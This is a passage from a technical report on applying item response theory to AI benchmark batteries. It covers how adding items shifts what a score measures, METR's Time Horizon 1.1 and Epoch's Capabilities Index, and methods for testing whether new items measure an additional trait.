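In matrix terms, the line's direction is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalue, where A has one row of discriminations per item. A group of items pulls the line towards its own direction, more strongly if the group is larger or its items discriminate more sharply.

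Liao, Bolt and Kim (2024) check this approximation in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*. They simulated 10,000 test takers answering 20 items on each of two traits that correlated at 0.3. The two sets of items were equally difficult and had similar discriminations. A one-trait 2PL model weighted the traits almost equally, at 0.543 and 0.547. The approximation is less stable when the traits are negatively correlated.

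### Two models that change places

Suppose two traits are uncorrelated in the cohort, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The old battery has 100 items with discriminations (1, 0.2), and the team adds items with discriminations (0.2, 1). Model P is at (2, 0) and model Q is at (0.5, 1.8). On the old battery, the composite scores are

P: 0.98 × 2 + 0.20 × 0 = 1.96

Q: 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1.8 = 0.84

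With 100 new items, the two groups have equal influence, so both weights are 1/√2, or about 0.71. P's score becomes 1.41 and Q's becomes 1.63, so Q now leads even though neither model has changed.

| New items added to 100 old ones | Weight of trait 1 | Weight of trait 2 | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 1.80 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.63 |
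| 200 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.84 |

The order changes at about 86 new items. If d = 0 for every item, the pass rates also reverse, from 88% for P and 70% for Q on the old items to 74% for P and 79% for Q on the battery with 100 new items. Rotating the axes does not change the order on either battery, because it changes the discriminations and the models' coordinates together.

The table applies when the team calibrates all the items together. If the team instead holds the old item parameters fixed, the new items get a discrimination of only about 0.34 on the old scale, compared with 1.02 for the old items, because they mostly measure something the old scale doesn't. With 100 items of each kind, P's estimate is then about 1.81 and Q's about 1.30, so P stays ahead. Fixing the parameters largely preserves the old composite but gives little weight to the trait the team added the new items to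 measure.

Fang says one overall score is justified if all the items measure the same composite or if the traits are highly correlated. In the example, scores on the 100-item and 200-item batteries correlate at 0.83. If the two traits correlated at 0.9 in the cohort, the scores would correlate at 0.99, and a model like P, with a gap of 2 between its traits, would be 4.5 standard deviations from the average gap. But the correlation describes only the models in the cohort, and a developer can produce a model like P by training its next model heavily on one of the traits. The choice of items then matters again.

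### When the harder items measure something else

The weights can also vary along the scale. Liao and colleagues repeated their simulation with the items for the second trait two units harder, on average, than those for the first. When the traits correlated at 0.5, the first trait had a weight of 0.63 and the second 0.39 among test takers below the middle of the scale. Above the middle, the weights were 0.38 and 0.63. The reference composite curved because easy items best distinguish among weak test takers and hard items among strong ones.

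They found the same pattern in a reading test that more than 75,000 American children took in kindergarten and first grade. The easiest items asked children to name letters, and the hardest asked them to fill in a missing word. From the lower half of the scale to the upper half, the weight of the letter trait fell from 0.44 to 0.16, while the weight of the trait behind the harder items rose from 0.72 to 0.92.

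Evaluation teams create the same conditions when they add harder tasks of a new kind, for example by adding long agent tasks to a battery of short questions. Weak models are then ranked mostly on the old trait and strong models mostly on the new one.

Psychometricians disagree about whether such a scale is acceptable. Liao and colleagues quote Carlson, who thinks it can still describe growth in a school subject whose content changes from grade to grade. Strachan and colleagues object that a changing composite distorts the scores. Carlson's position is reasonable for ranking models of similar strength, since nearby scores reflect nearly the same mixture. A claim that progress has sped up is harder to defend, because it compares units at the bottom and top of the scale, which reflect different mixtures.

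### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. The length of a task is the time that a skilled person needs for it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which its fitted chance of success is one half. METR fits this curve for each model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. The formula resembles the 2PL, with ln h as the trait level and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the model rather than the item. Since task difficulty comes from human completion times and METR fits each model separately, adding a model cannot change any other model's result. A retained task keeps its difficulty unless METR revises its length, so there are no scales to link.

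METR's time horizon estimates changed when it changed its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, increasing the suite from 170 to 228. METR also revised 53 tasks, changing the human time estimates for 26 of them. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the later GPT-4 version rose from 16 to 59. The frontier horizon's doubling time, measured since 2023, fell from 165 to 131 days.

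METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. It calls this a natural result of updating the tasks without rigid selection criteria, and thinks the new suite is enough of an improvement to justify slightly changing the quantity being estimated.

At the same time, METR switched its evaluation software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It tested this change separately by running some models with both programs. The table gives the time horizons in minutes for the three models that METR ran in all four combinations of task set and software.

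| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new tasks, the two programs give nearly the same horizons. With either program, the new tasks lower the weakest model's horizon, hardly change the middle model's and raise the strongest model's. The steeper trend therefore comes mainly from the tasks. The software also had some effect, since GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria on the old tasks.

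The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is less reassuring than it appears. METR points out that the interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks.

Changing the mix of tasks can shift a model's horizon even when every task's length is correct. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes on software tasks and 15 minutes on machine-learning tasks, with β = 1. Its overall horizon is 30 minutes if half the tasks at each length are software tasks, and about 43 minutes if three quarters are. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction.

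A few tasks can greatly change the scores of the strongest models. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over seven. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks where the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

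Human times also contain errors. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The time a person needs for a task also may not match how hard the task is for a language model. METR says it has not yet fully explored refinements such as separate difficulties for language models.

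In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so METR's current figures differ from those of January. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, version 1.1 was still the current suite in May 2026, when METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

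Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines whole benchmarks instead of tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

The score is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. This is the 2PL curve with a benchmark in place of an item and an average score in place of a pass or fail. Ho and colleagues fitted it by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, and the models scored on several benchmarks link the benchmarks to a common scale.

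Setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The index itself uses rescaled numbers and continuously updated data. Adding more strong models does not by itself shift this scale, as it would a scale based on the cohort's average. But each new benchmark enters a joint fit, so it can still change the estimates of old models.

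Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are partly arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same. Suppose a model's coding score implies a capability of 2 and its mathematics score implies 1, with equal slopes. The fit puts the model near 1.5, and splitting the coding benchmark raises that estimate to about 1.67. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 of one another, so a shift of this size could change their order.

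They suggest fitting the individual questions instead, which they could not do because many benchmarks publish only averages. This would solve the splitting problem, because an IRT likelihood doesn't depend on which file a question came from. But benchmarks with more questions would then count more. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has 198, so MMLU would count about 70 times as much if the questions discriminated equally well. METR compromises between weighting every task equally and weighting every group of similar tasks equally. It weights each task by one over the square root of its group's size, so a group of 16 tasks counts as much as four separate tasks.

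Large differences between models are less sensitive to these choices. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85), even though the two measures use largely different tasks. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. Their prediction errors also show some specialisation by developer.

### Average performance or latent trait

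Whether an added item improves a score or changes its meaning depends partly on what the team means by capability. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that evaluators rarely define the term. Most benchmark reports treat capability as average performance over some distribution of questions, in line with classical test theory. IRT treats it as a latent trait that produces the answers.

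The two definitions can lead to different conclusions from the same results. Jo and Wilson tested seven open-weight models on eight tasks, including choosing words from a category and recognising sarcasm. The models generally ranked similarly under both definitions. One Qwen model, however, was equally accurate on the word and sarcasm tasks but had a lower trait estimate on sarcasm because the word questions were harder.

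If capability is average performance, the team has to specify the range of tasks and how much each kind counts. Suppose a model passes 80% of coding tasks and 40% of browser tasks. On 100 coding and 50 browser tasks, its pass rate is 67%. If the team adds 50 browser tasks of the same kind, the pass rate drops to 60%. A team that had decided in advance to count the two kinds equally would report 60% both times, and the extra tasks would only make the figure more precise. METR says its update similarly showed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

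If capability is a latent trait, the mix of difficulties doesn't matter once all the items are on one scale, but every item has to measure the same trait.

| Added items | Capability as average performance | Capability as a latent trait |
|---|---|---|
| More items drawn from the same distribution | Same quantity, estimated more precisely | Same quantity, estimated more precisely |
| Harder items that measure the same trait | Different quantity, unless the team reweights the items | Same quantity after linking |
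| Items on a neglected part of the intended domain, which draw on another trait | Better coverage of the intended quantity | Different composite, unless the new trait gets its own score |

The two views conflict most in the last row. Suppose a battery is meant to measure how much a model could help with cyberattacks, but has no items on deceiving people into revealing passwords. On the average-performance view, the old score was incomplete, and adding such items corrects it. On the latent-trait view, the old score may have been a sound measure of technical skill, and adding deception items makes the score harder to interpret. The models' answers can show whether a second trait is present, but whether that trait belongs in the score depends on what the team wants to know.

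Jo and Wilson argue that a benchmark involves assumptions about which variation is meaningful, even if evaluators treat it as an engineering tool that need only be simple, standard and correlated with later performance. They add that people often reuse the scores from such tools for wider claims. This matters especially for a growing battery, because a pass rate that helps developers choose between two versions of a model this week may be no use for comparing this year's models with last year's.

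Averages require no fitted curve and no assumption about the number of traits, but few batteries define a distribution of tasks. Jo and Wilson conclude that neither theory is strictly better.

Some models replace the single score with a profile of skills, so a new kind of item can add a skill without being averaged into the others. But a profile also depends on the assumed structure. When Jo and Wilson used a structure that included world knowledge, the same answers produced markedly higher scores for social reasoning, because they could attribute some failures to missing knowledge.

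The two views have similar requirements. *A Nonparametric Multidimensional IRT Approach with Applications to Ability Estimation* argues that estimating the intended ability consistently requires assuming an infinite pool of items. Under that assumption, an actual test is a finite selection from the pool, and the estimate should approach the intended ability as the test grows. On this account, a team that wants to measure a latent trait must define which items could belong to the battery, much as a team that reports an average must define its range of tasks.

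## Testing whether added items need another dimension

After a team has decided which items belong in its battery, it can test whether the new items measure the same thing as the old ones. The null hypothesis is that the old trait or traits explain the answers to both sets of items. If so, θ is all the team needs to know about a model to predict its chance of passing each new probe.

If the new probes also depend on a second trait, models with the same θ will differ in that trait, and those with more of it will pass more of the new probes. Results on the new probes will then correlate with one another even among models with equal θ. In the earlier example, 100 old items have discriminations (1, 0.2) and 100 new ones have (0.2, 1), on two traits that are uncorrelated in the cohort.

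### Correlations between residuals

Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984, is the correlation between two items' residuals across the cohort. To compute the residuals, the analyst fits a one-trait model, estimates every language model's θ, and subtracts the predicted chance of passing from each result. A language model with an 80% chance of passing an item has a residual of 0.2 if it passes and −0.8 if it fails.

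In the example, Q3 depends on which items the team uses to estimate θ. If it uses only the old items, Q3 between two new items averages about 0.15. If it uses all 200, the average falls to about 0.06, and Q3 between an old and a new item is about −0.06. The combined θ lies between the two traits, so the two groups of items deviate from it in opposite directions. *Conditional Covariance-Based Nonparametric Multidimensionality Assessment* (Stout, Habing and colleagues, 1996) gives the rule for two traits: the leftover covariance is positive for items on the same side of the direction that the score measures, and negative for items on opposite sides. A team that suspects its new probes measure another dimension should therefore estimate θ from the old items.

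Even 0.15 is below the usual cut-off of 0.2. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen’s Q3*, found cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7 in published work, with little evidence behind any of them. They simulated one-trait data for 204 combinations of test length, sample size and other conditions. The largest Q3 that arose by chance fell as the sample grew and rose with the number of items, so no single cut-off suits every battery.

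Q3 is also biased. When every item is used to estimate θ, the average Q3 is slightly negative even if one trait explains all the dependence between items, so Christensen and colleagues recommend judging the largest value relative to that average. When only the old items are used, the bias among the new items is positive, because their residuals all share the error in the θ estimate. That error is larger when there are few old items, and it can make the new probes look like a separate dimension.

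The average Q3 over many pairs of items is more informative than the Q3 for any one pair. With 100 unrelated models, a single Q3 has a standard error of about 0.1, so a value of 0.15 could easily arise by chance. An average of 0.15 over all 4,950 pairs of 100 new items would be strong evidence of a second trait.

### DIMTEST and DETECT

Stout and colleagues describe two procedures that don't require fitting curves. Both procedures sort test takers into groups by the number of items they passed and calculate the covariance between pairs of items within each group.

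To run DIMTEST, the analyst chooses the suspect items in advance, here the new probes, and groups the models by their scores on the old items. Within each group, the analyst adds up the covariances between all pairs of new probes. The analyst then averages these totals over the groups, subtracts the bias expected from one-trait data, and divides by the standard error. A large result is evidence against a single trait.

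DETECT tries many ways of sorting the items into clusters, so it does not require a suspect set. For each sorting, it averages the covariances over all pairs of items, after reversing the sign for pairs whose items are in different clusters. The sorting with the highest average best describes the battery's structure. If it separates the old items from the new ones, the new items probably measure something else.

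Both procedures need many models at each score. Stout and colleagues applied them to the American law school admission test, which has far more test takers than any leaderboard has models. With 100 models and 100 old items, most scores would have only one or two models, so the team would have to merge scores into wide bands. Models within a band then differ in θ, which makes the added probes correlate even if they measure nothing new.

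### Parallel analysis

Each eigenvalue of a correlation matrix is the variance of one component, which is a weighted sum of the items or benchmarks. The eigenvalues add up to the number of items or benchmarks. In parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, the analyst keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those of random data with the same numbers of rows and columns.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the random-data limit of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its limit of 1.57, so the method kept one factor.

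That limit is very hard to exceed in a battery with one dominant factor. The first component left 12 − 9.53 = 2.47 units of variance for the other eleven components, and the second would have needed 64% of that to pass. If the leftover variance were evenly spread noise, the second eigenvalue would be only about 0.4. The observed 0.91 therefore hints at further structure, although one benchmark that correlates weakly with the rest could also produce it.

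Zhu's other test supports that reading. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with tools. Zhu predicted each of them from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their average or three factors. The mean squared error was about 0.225 with the average and 0.188 with three factors, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from 0.019 to 0.055. Three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, so the battery seems to have more than one dimension but no separate "economic" one. The average did better than three factors with tree-based methods, but those methods were less accurate overall.

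### Nested models and held-out answers

A team can also fit a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional model and compare them with a likelihood-ratio test. In the two-dimensional model, the old items depend on one trait, θ₁, the new items depend on another, θ₂, and the team estimates the correlation between the traits. The one-dimensional model is the special case in which that correlation is 1. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the usual chi-square cut-off does not apply, and the team has to find the cut-off by simulation.

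A richer model always fits the data at least as well as a simpler one, so it is fairer to hide some cells of the response matrix, fit each model to the rest, and compare how well the models predict the hidden cells. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures on answers from more than 4,000 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The most flexible structure reproduced the correlations between items best but predicted held-out answers poorly. It gave a randomly chosen pass a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 77% of the time, compared with 90% for a structure with a single trait. The best structures, including a bifactor model, reached 95%. In a bifactor model, each item depends on a general trait and on one specific to its benchmark.

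A team should compare a multidimensional model with the best one-dimensional model it can build. In their HarmBench audit, Stewart and colleagues reduced the held-out error from 0.470 to 0.322 by adding a floor to a one-trait 2PL. A model with three traits and no floor reached 0.258. If they had compared it only with the plain 2PL, they would have credited the extra traits with the whole improvement, although adding a floor to the one-trait model achieved most of it.

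### Correlations corrected for unreliability

The most readable result is the correlation between the models' trait levels on the old and the new items. Measurement error lowers the observed correlation r, so the analyst divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(R_old × R_new)

Suppose the old items have a reliability of 0.9, the new probes have a reliability of 0.7, and scores on the two sets correlate at 0.60. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.60/√(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.76. With 50 unrelated models, the 95% interval for the corrected correlation runs from about 0.49 to 0.95, even if the team knows both reliabilities exactly. The two sets probably measure different traits, but the interval is too wide to show how different they are.

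The team can estimate a reliability by splitting a set of items into random halves and correlating the models' scores on the two halves. A correlation of h between the halves implies a reliability of 2h/(1 + h) for the full set, so 0.54 gives 0.70. The reliabilities must come from the same cohort as r, because a cohort with less variation in the trait has lower reliabilities. If the team underestimates the reliabilities, the corrected correlation is too high and can exceed 1.

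### How fixed parameters hide a dimension

Fixed-parameter calibration assumes that the new probes need no other dimension, and it fits them to the old scale whatever they measure. The new probes in the example have a discrimination of only about 0.34 on that scale, so they look like poor items. A team that routinely drops weak items would discard the only ones that measure the new trait.

Calibrating the new probes separately helps show whether they measure a different trait or are badly written or graded. On their own scale, their discrimination is about 1.02, as high as that of the old items. Faulty probes would usually have low discrimination in both calibrations. Residuals also correlate among probes that share a trait, whereas random grading errors don't produce this pattern.

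A good one-factor fit is also inconclusive. Takayama and Shimizu, who ran such fits for all 57 MMLU subjects, caution that the factor can have loadings of either sign. A probe that stronger models fail more often could therefore fit one factor well, even though it breaks the assumption that the chance of passing rises with the trait.

### False dimensions

Ordinary correlations between pass-or-fail results depend on how difficult the items are. If 90% of models pass one item and 10% pass another, the correlation between them cannot exceed 0.11, even if every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one. Two items with equal pass rates can correlate perfectly. Easy old items and hard new ones can therefore form separate clusters even when they all measure the same trait. Tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the continuous traits behind two pass-or-fail results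 are related, largely remove this effect, but they are unstable in small cohorts when hardly any model passes one of the items.

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) show how much a count of dimensions can shrink under closer checks. They calculated the number of dimensions in a benchmark from its eigenvalues λ as (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is 1 if one component has all the variance and K if K components share it equally. For BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark with results from 153 models, this gave 29 dimensions. A tetrachoric correction reduced the number to about 16. Only eight components were larger than those found after shuffling each task's results among the models. When they split the models into random halves, only the first component clearly reappeared, with an average correlation of 0.86 between halves. The second was marginal at 0.69.

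Near-duplicate items also produce leftover correlations. Christensen and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire that asks whether people can walk several miles and whether they can walk one. Anyone who can do the first can also do the second. On a benchmark of function calling, Sha and Zhao found correlations of up to 0.84 between simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript. A team can keep one probe from each group of near-copies and repeat the test. If the new probes share a trait, those with different wording and content will still correlate.

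Related models can cause a less obvious false alarm. Suppose one family makes up a fifth of the cohort and passes the new probes 30 percentage points more often than other models with the same θ. This alone gives the new probes an average Q3 of about 0.06, as much as the second trait produced when the team estimated θ from all 200 items. Shuffling each item's results separately, as Sha and Zhao did, breaks up the families and so sets the cut-off too low. Hardy and colleagues warn that including many fine-tunes of a few base models biases the estimated structure towards the largest families. The team should repeat its test, leaving out one large family at a time.

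### A simulated reference distribution and its power

Christensen and colleagues recommend simulating the cut-off for each data set from the fitted one-trait model. For language models, the simulation should keep the real cohort's families, trait levels and missing cells. It should also include a random effect for each combination of family and item, with its size estimated from the old items, so that models in the same family share errors. The evaluation team then runs the whole analysis on several hundred simulated response matrices and uses the 95th percentile of the test statistic as the cut-off. Because the simulated data contain the same easy and hard items, the cut-off also accounts for the effect of difficulty.

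Even with a proper cut-off to prevent false alarms, the test can miss a second trait if the cohort is small. The table gives the chance of detecting a second trait from the correlation between old and new scores. It assumes one model per family, reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| True correlation between the traits | Chance of detection with 40 families | Families needed for an 80% chance |
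|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15% | 630 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 180 |
| 0.80 | 65% | 60 |
| 0.70 | 87% | 33 |

With only a few dozen families, a team is likely to detect a new trait only if it differs substantially from the old one, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the new items fit. Writing more probes is often easier than finding more families. About four times as many new probes would raise their reliability from 0.7 to 0.9. If the true correlation between the two traits is 0.9, this reduces the number of families needed from about 180 to 55.

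### Two dimensions in MMLU

With enough data, even a tiny departure from a single trait becomes detectable. Paquin and Jain estimated two abilities for each of their 1,000 models, one for MMLU's science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) questions and one for the rest. They took this division from the benchmark's designers, so they could not tune it to the answers. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, with practically no probability of a value above 0.99 under the fitted model. After correction for unreliability, scores on equally long sets of STEM and other questions correlated at 0.977.

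They also hid 5% of the cells, 703,696 answers, before fitting. The two-dimensional model predicted these answers better by 243.6 nats (log-likelihood in natural logarithms), or 8.2 standard errors. The second figure is too optimistic because some of the models are related, but this would have to inflate the variance about 17-fold for the improvement to no longer be significant at the 5% level.

Averaged over all the hidden cells, the improvement is 0.00035 nats per answer, which is like raising the probability of the correct prediction from 70% to 70.02%. For 83.5% of the models, the two standardised abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Reporting a single MMLU score therefore loses very little information for most purposes.

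The exceptions can still matter to someone choosing a model for mathematics, who should look at the STEM score. Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations above its non-STEM ability, and Paquin and Jain found that most models with large gaps in this direction were tuned for reasoning. The 22% mismatch between the overall and STEM top 50s, reported earlier, is weaker evidence of a STEM trait, because randomly chosen groups of whole subjects had a similar mismatch of 22.4%.

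Whether another dimension matters depends on the size of the gap between each model's two traits, which a significance test does not measure. For standardised traits with correlation ρ, the gap has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.26 when ρ = 0.965 and 0.63 when ρ = 0.8. Paquin and Jain had enough data to detect the smaller gap, but a team with 40 families and a short set of probes would miss the larger one about a third of the time. The team should report the corrected correlation with its interval and compare the likely gaps with the differences between models that would change a decision.

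### A general factor across benchmarks

Capability benchmarks correlate strongly with one another. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and it was nearly as high between categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes that this is because all these models first learned to predict internet text. The pattern may not extend beyond capabilities, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors for eight safety benchmarks.

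A strong general factor partly reflects which models are in the cohort. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so different abilities correlate in a cohort with a wide range of release dates and sizes. Suppose two abilities each consist of general progress plus an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. If progress has a standard deviation of 2 in the cohort, the abilities correlate at 0.8. Among models released at about the same time, progress might have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation would be only 0.2.

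Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variance in the general factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for the drop included zero. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, correlated at about 0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 better-known ones. A team that compares models of similar age should test for dimensions among such models.

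Krakauer (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026) argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer acknowledges that this is too little data to confirm a second factor.

Hardy and colleagues, with a far larger sample, also found a strong general factor with further structure beneath it. Even their best-fitting statistical models left correlations between items unexplained. When they shuffled the labels that assign items to benchmarks, flexible statistical models still fitted well, so the extra dimensions do not correspond neatly to the benchmarks. The overall leaderboard ranking correlated at 0.86 with the ranking on the general factor, but only one AI model was in the top 1% of both.

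### Claudiness

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham examined whether the benchmark scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index reflect more than a general factor. The first component had positive weights on the benchmarks and captured about half the variance. The second was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component tended to do well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as "Claude". The five models with the highest scores on the component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

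Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their one-number model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better. Both analyses draw on Epoch AI's benchmark collection, so this finding is not independent confirmation.

Burnham treats the component as slight evidence that developers have to work on different abilities separately, and that models score well on everything because developers invest in everything. The alternative is that one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks. Both would produce a large general factor in today's scores, but if developers improve each ability separately, scores on a new kind of probe could stop tracking the old score as soon as a developer changes its priorities.

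The component could also be a family effect, which can produce false dimensions. Burnham filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made related models look even more alike. Repeating the analysis without the Claude models would be a simple check. If agent tasks still separated from vision and mathematics among the remaining models, the component would look more like a general trait. If the contrast disappeared, the component would describe how Anthropic's models differ from the others, and a battery with more agent tasks would still favour them.

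## Telling a new trait from an effect of the test format

A second dimension can have strong statistical support without being a trait that anyone meant to measure. Burnham's second component separated agent tasks from image questions and very hard mathematics, but the two groups also differ in format. An agent task needs a scaffold, the software that lets a language model use tools and work in many steps, while a mathematics question needs only a prompt and an answer. The component could reflect skill at working in many steps, or how well each model works with a particular scaffold.

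### Format features that can look like a trait

Any feature of the format can produce a dimension if it affects many items in the same way and some language models more than others.

- Answer position and label: a model may favour the first option, or the one labelled A. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two variants of Mistral 7B whose totals on 250 questions about humorous edits of names differed by only four. One did about 30 percentage points better than the other when the correct answer was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C.
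- Scoring method: an evaluator can let a model write its answer, or compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options. The same model may pass an item under one method and fail it under the other.
- Language: when Dhar and colleagues compared translations of MGSM, item difficulties correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but at only 0.19 between French and Telugu.
- Scaffold: GPT-4o's time horizon on METR's old tasks changed with the evaluation software.
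- Judge: if a judge is lenient towards one style of answer, models that write in that style gain on every item it grades.

### The multidimensional account of DIF

According to *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* (Ackerman and Ma, 2024), an item has DIF between two groups if and only if it draws on a second trait and the groups differ in that trait among models with the same level of the main one.

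Suppose the log-odds of passing an item are a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d, with the same parameters for every language model. If the analyst matches models on θ₁ alone, the chance of passing in group g is an average over the group's levels of θ₂:

P_g(θ₁) = ∫ P(θ₁, θ₂) f_g(θ₂ | θ₁) dθ₂

Here f_g is the distribution of θ₂ among the group's models at that θ₁. The function P is the same for both groups, so P_g can differ between them only if a₂ is not zero and f_g differs.

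If the traits are normally distributed, the average θ₂ at a given θ₁ is

μ₂ + ρ(σ₂/σ₁)(θ₁ − μ₁)

where μ and σ are the group's means and standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between its traits. The gap between the groups in this average, multiplied by a₂, is roughly their gap in log-odds. The table compares recent models with old ones on an item with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5. All standard deviations are 1, and the traits correlate at 0.4 unless stated otherwise.

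| How recent models differ from old ones | Gap in θ₂ at equal θ₁ | Gap in log-odds | DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit higher on θ₂ | 1 | 0.5 | Uniform |
| Two units higher on θ₁, same average θ₂ | −0.8 | −0.4 | Uniform |
| Traits correlate at 0.8 instead of 0.2 | 0.6θ₁ | 0.3θ₁ | Non-uniform |
| No difference | 0 | 0 | None |

In the second row, recent models are no worse on θ₂ on average, but θ₁ = 1 is low for a recent model and high for an old one. Since the traits correlate, a recent model at θ₁ = 1 tends to have less of θ₂ than an old model at the same level. Progress on the main trait can therefore cause DIF by itself, which is a risk for growing batteries. The last row shows that an absence of DIF is not evidence of a single dimension, because the groups may have the same distribution of the second trait.

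Ackerman and Ma describe a simulation with 30 items that ranged from measuring only one trait to measuring only a second. One group of test takers was stronger on the first trait and the other on the second. When the researchers matched test takers on total score, the nine items at each end showed DIF in every run, but no item did when they matched on both traits. If DIF disappears once a team matches models on a suspected format trait as well as θ, that trait probably explains it.

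DIF can also arise between groups with identical traits if they solve the items differently. Strength in one trait might make up for weakness in a second trait in only one of the groups. Models that can run code and models that cannot might differ in this way on arithmetic items.

### Nuisance or part of the target

Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, distinguish the target ability, which is the trait a test should measure, from nuisance determinants, which are any other traits that affect the answers. Their example is a mathematics test whose word problems depend too much on reading English. Each problem may be only slightly biased against pupils still learning English, but together they can bias the whole test.

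Their procedure therefore examines a set of suspect items together. The analyst matches test takers on a "valid subtest", a set of items that measures only the target, and compares the groups' average number of passes on the suspect items. If each of 20 new probes lowers one group's pass rate by three percentage points, the difference may be hard to notice in any single probe, but that group will average 0.6 fewer passes across the set.

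The formulas treat θ₁ and θ₂ alike, so they cannot identify which trait is the nuisance. Shealy and Stout regard the choice of a valid subtest as a question of construct validity that requires expert opinion or data from outside the test. Suppose new probes require a model to return its answer in a strict file format. Skill at formatting is a nuisance if the battery is meant to measure medical knowledge, but part of the target if the battery is meant to measure whether a model can take over a step in a hospital's software. Wallin and Huang point out that apparent DIF can arise because the analyst matched groups on only part of the intended construct. The remedy is then to match on the whole construct rather than delete the item.

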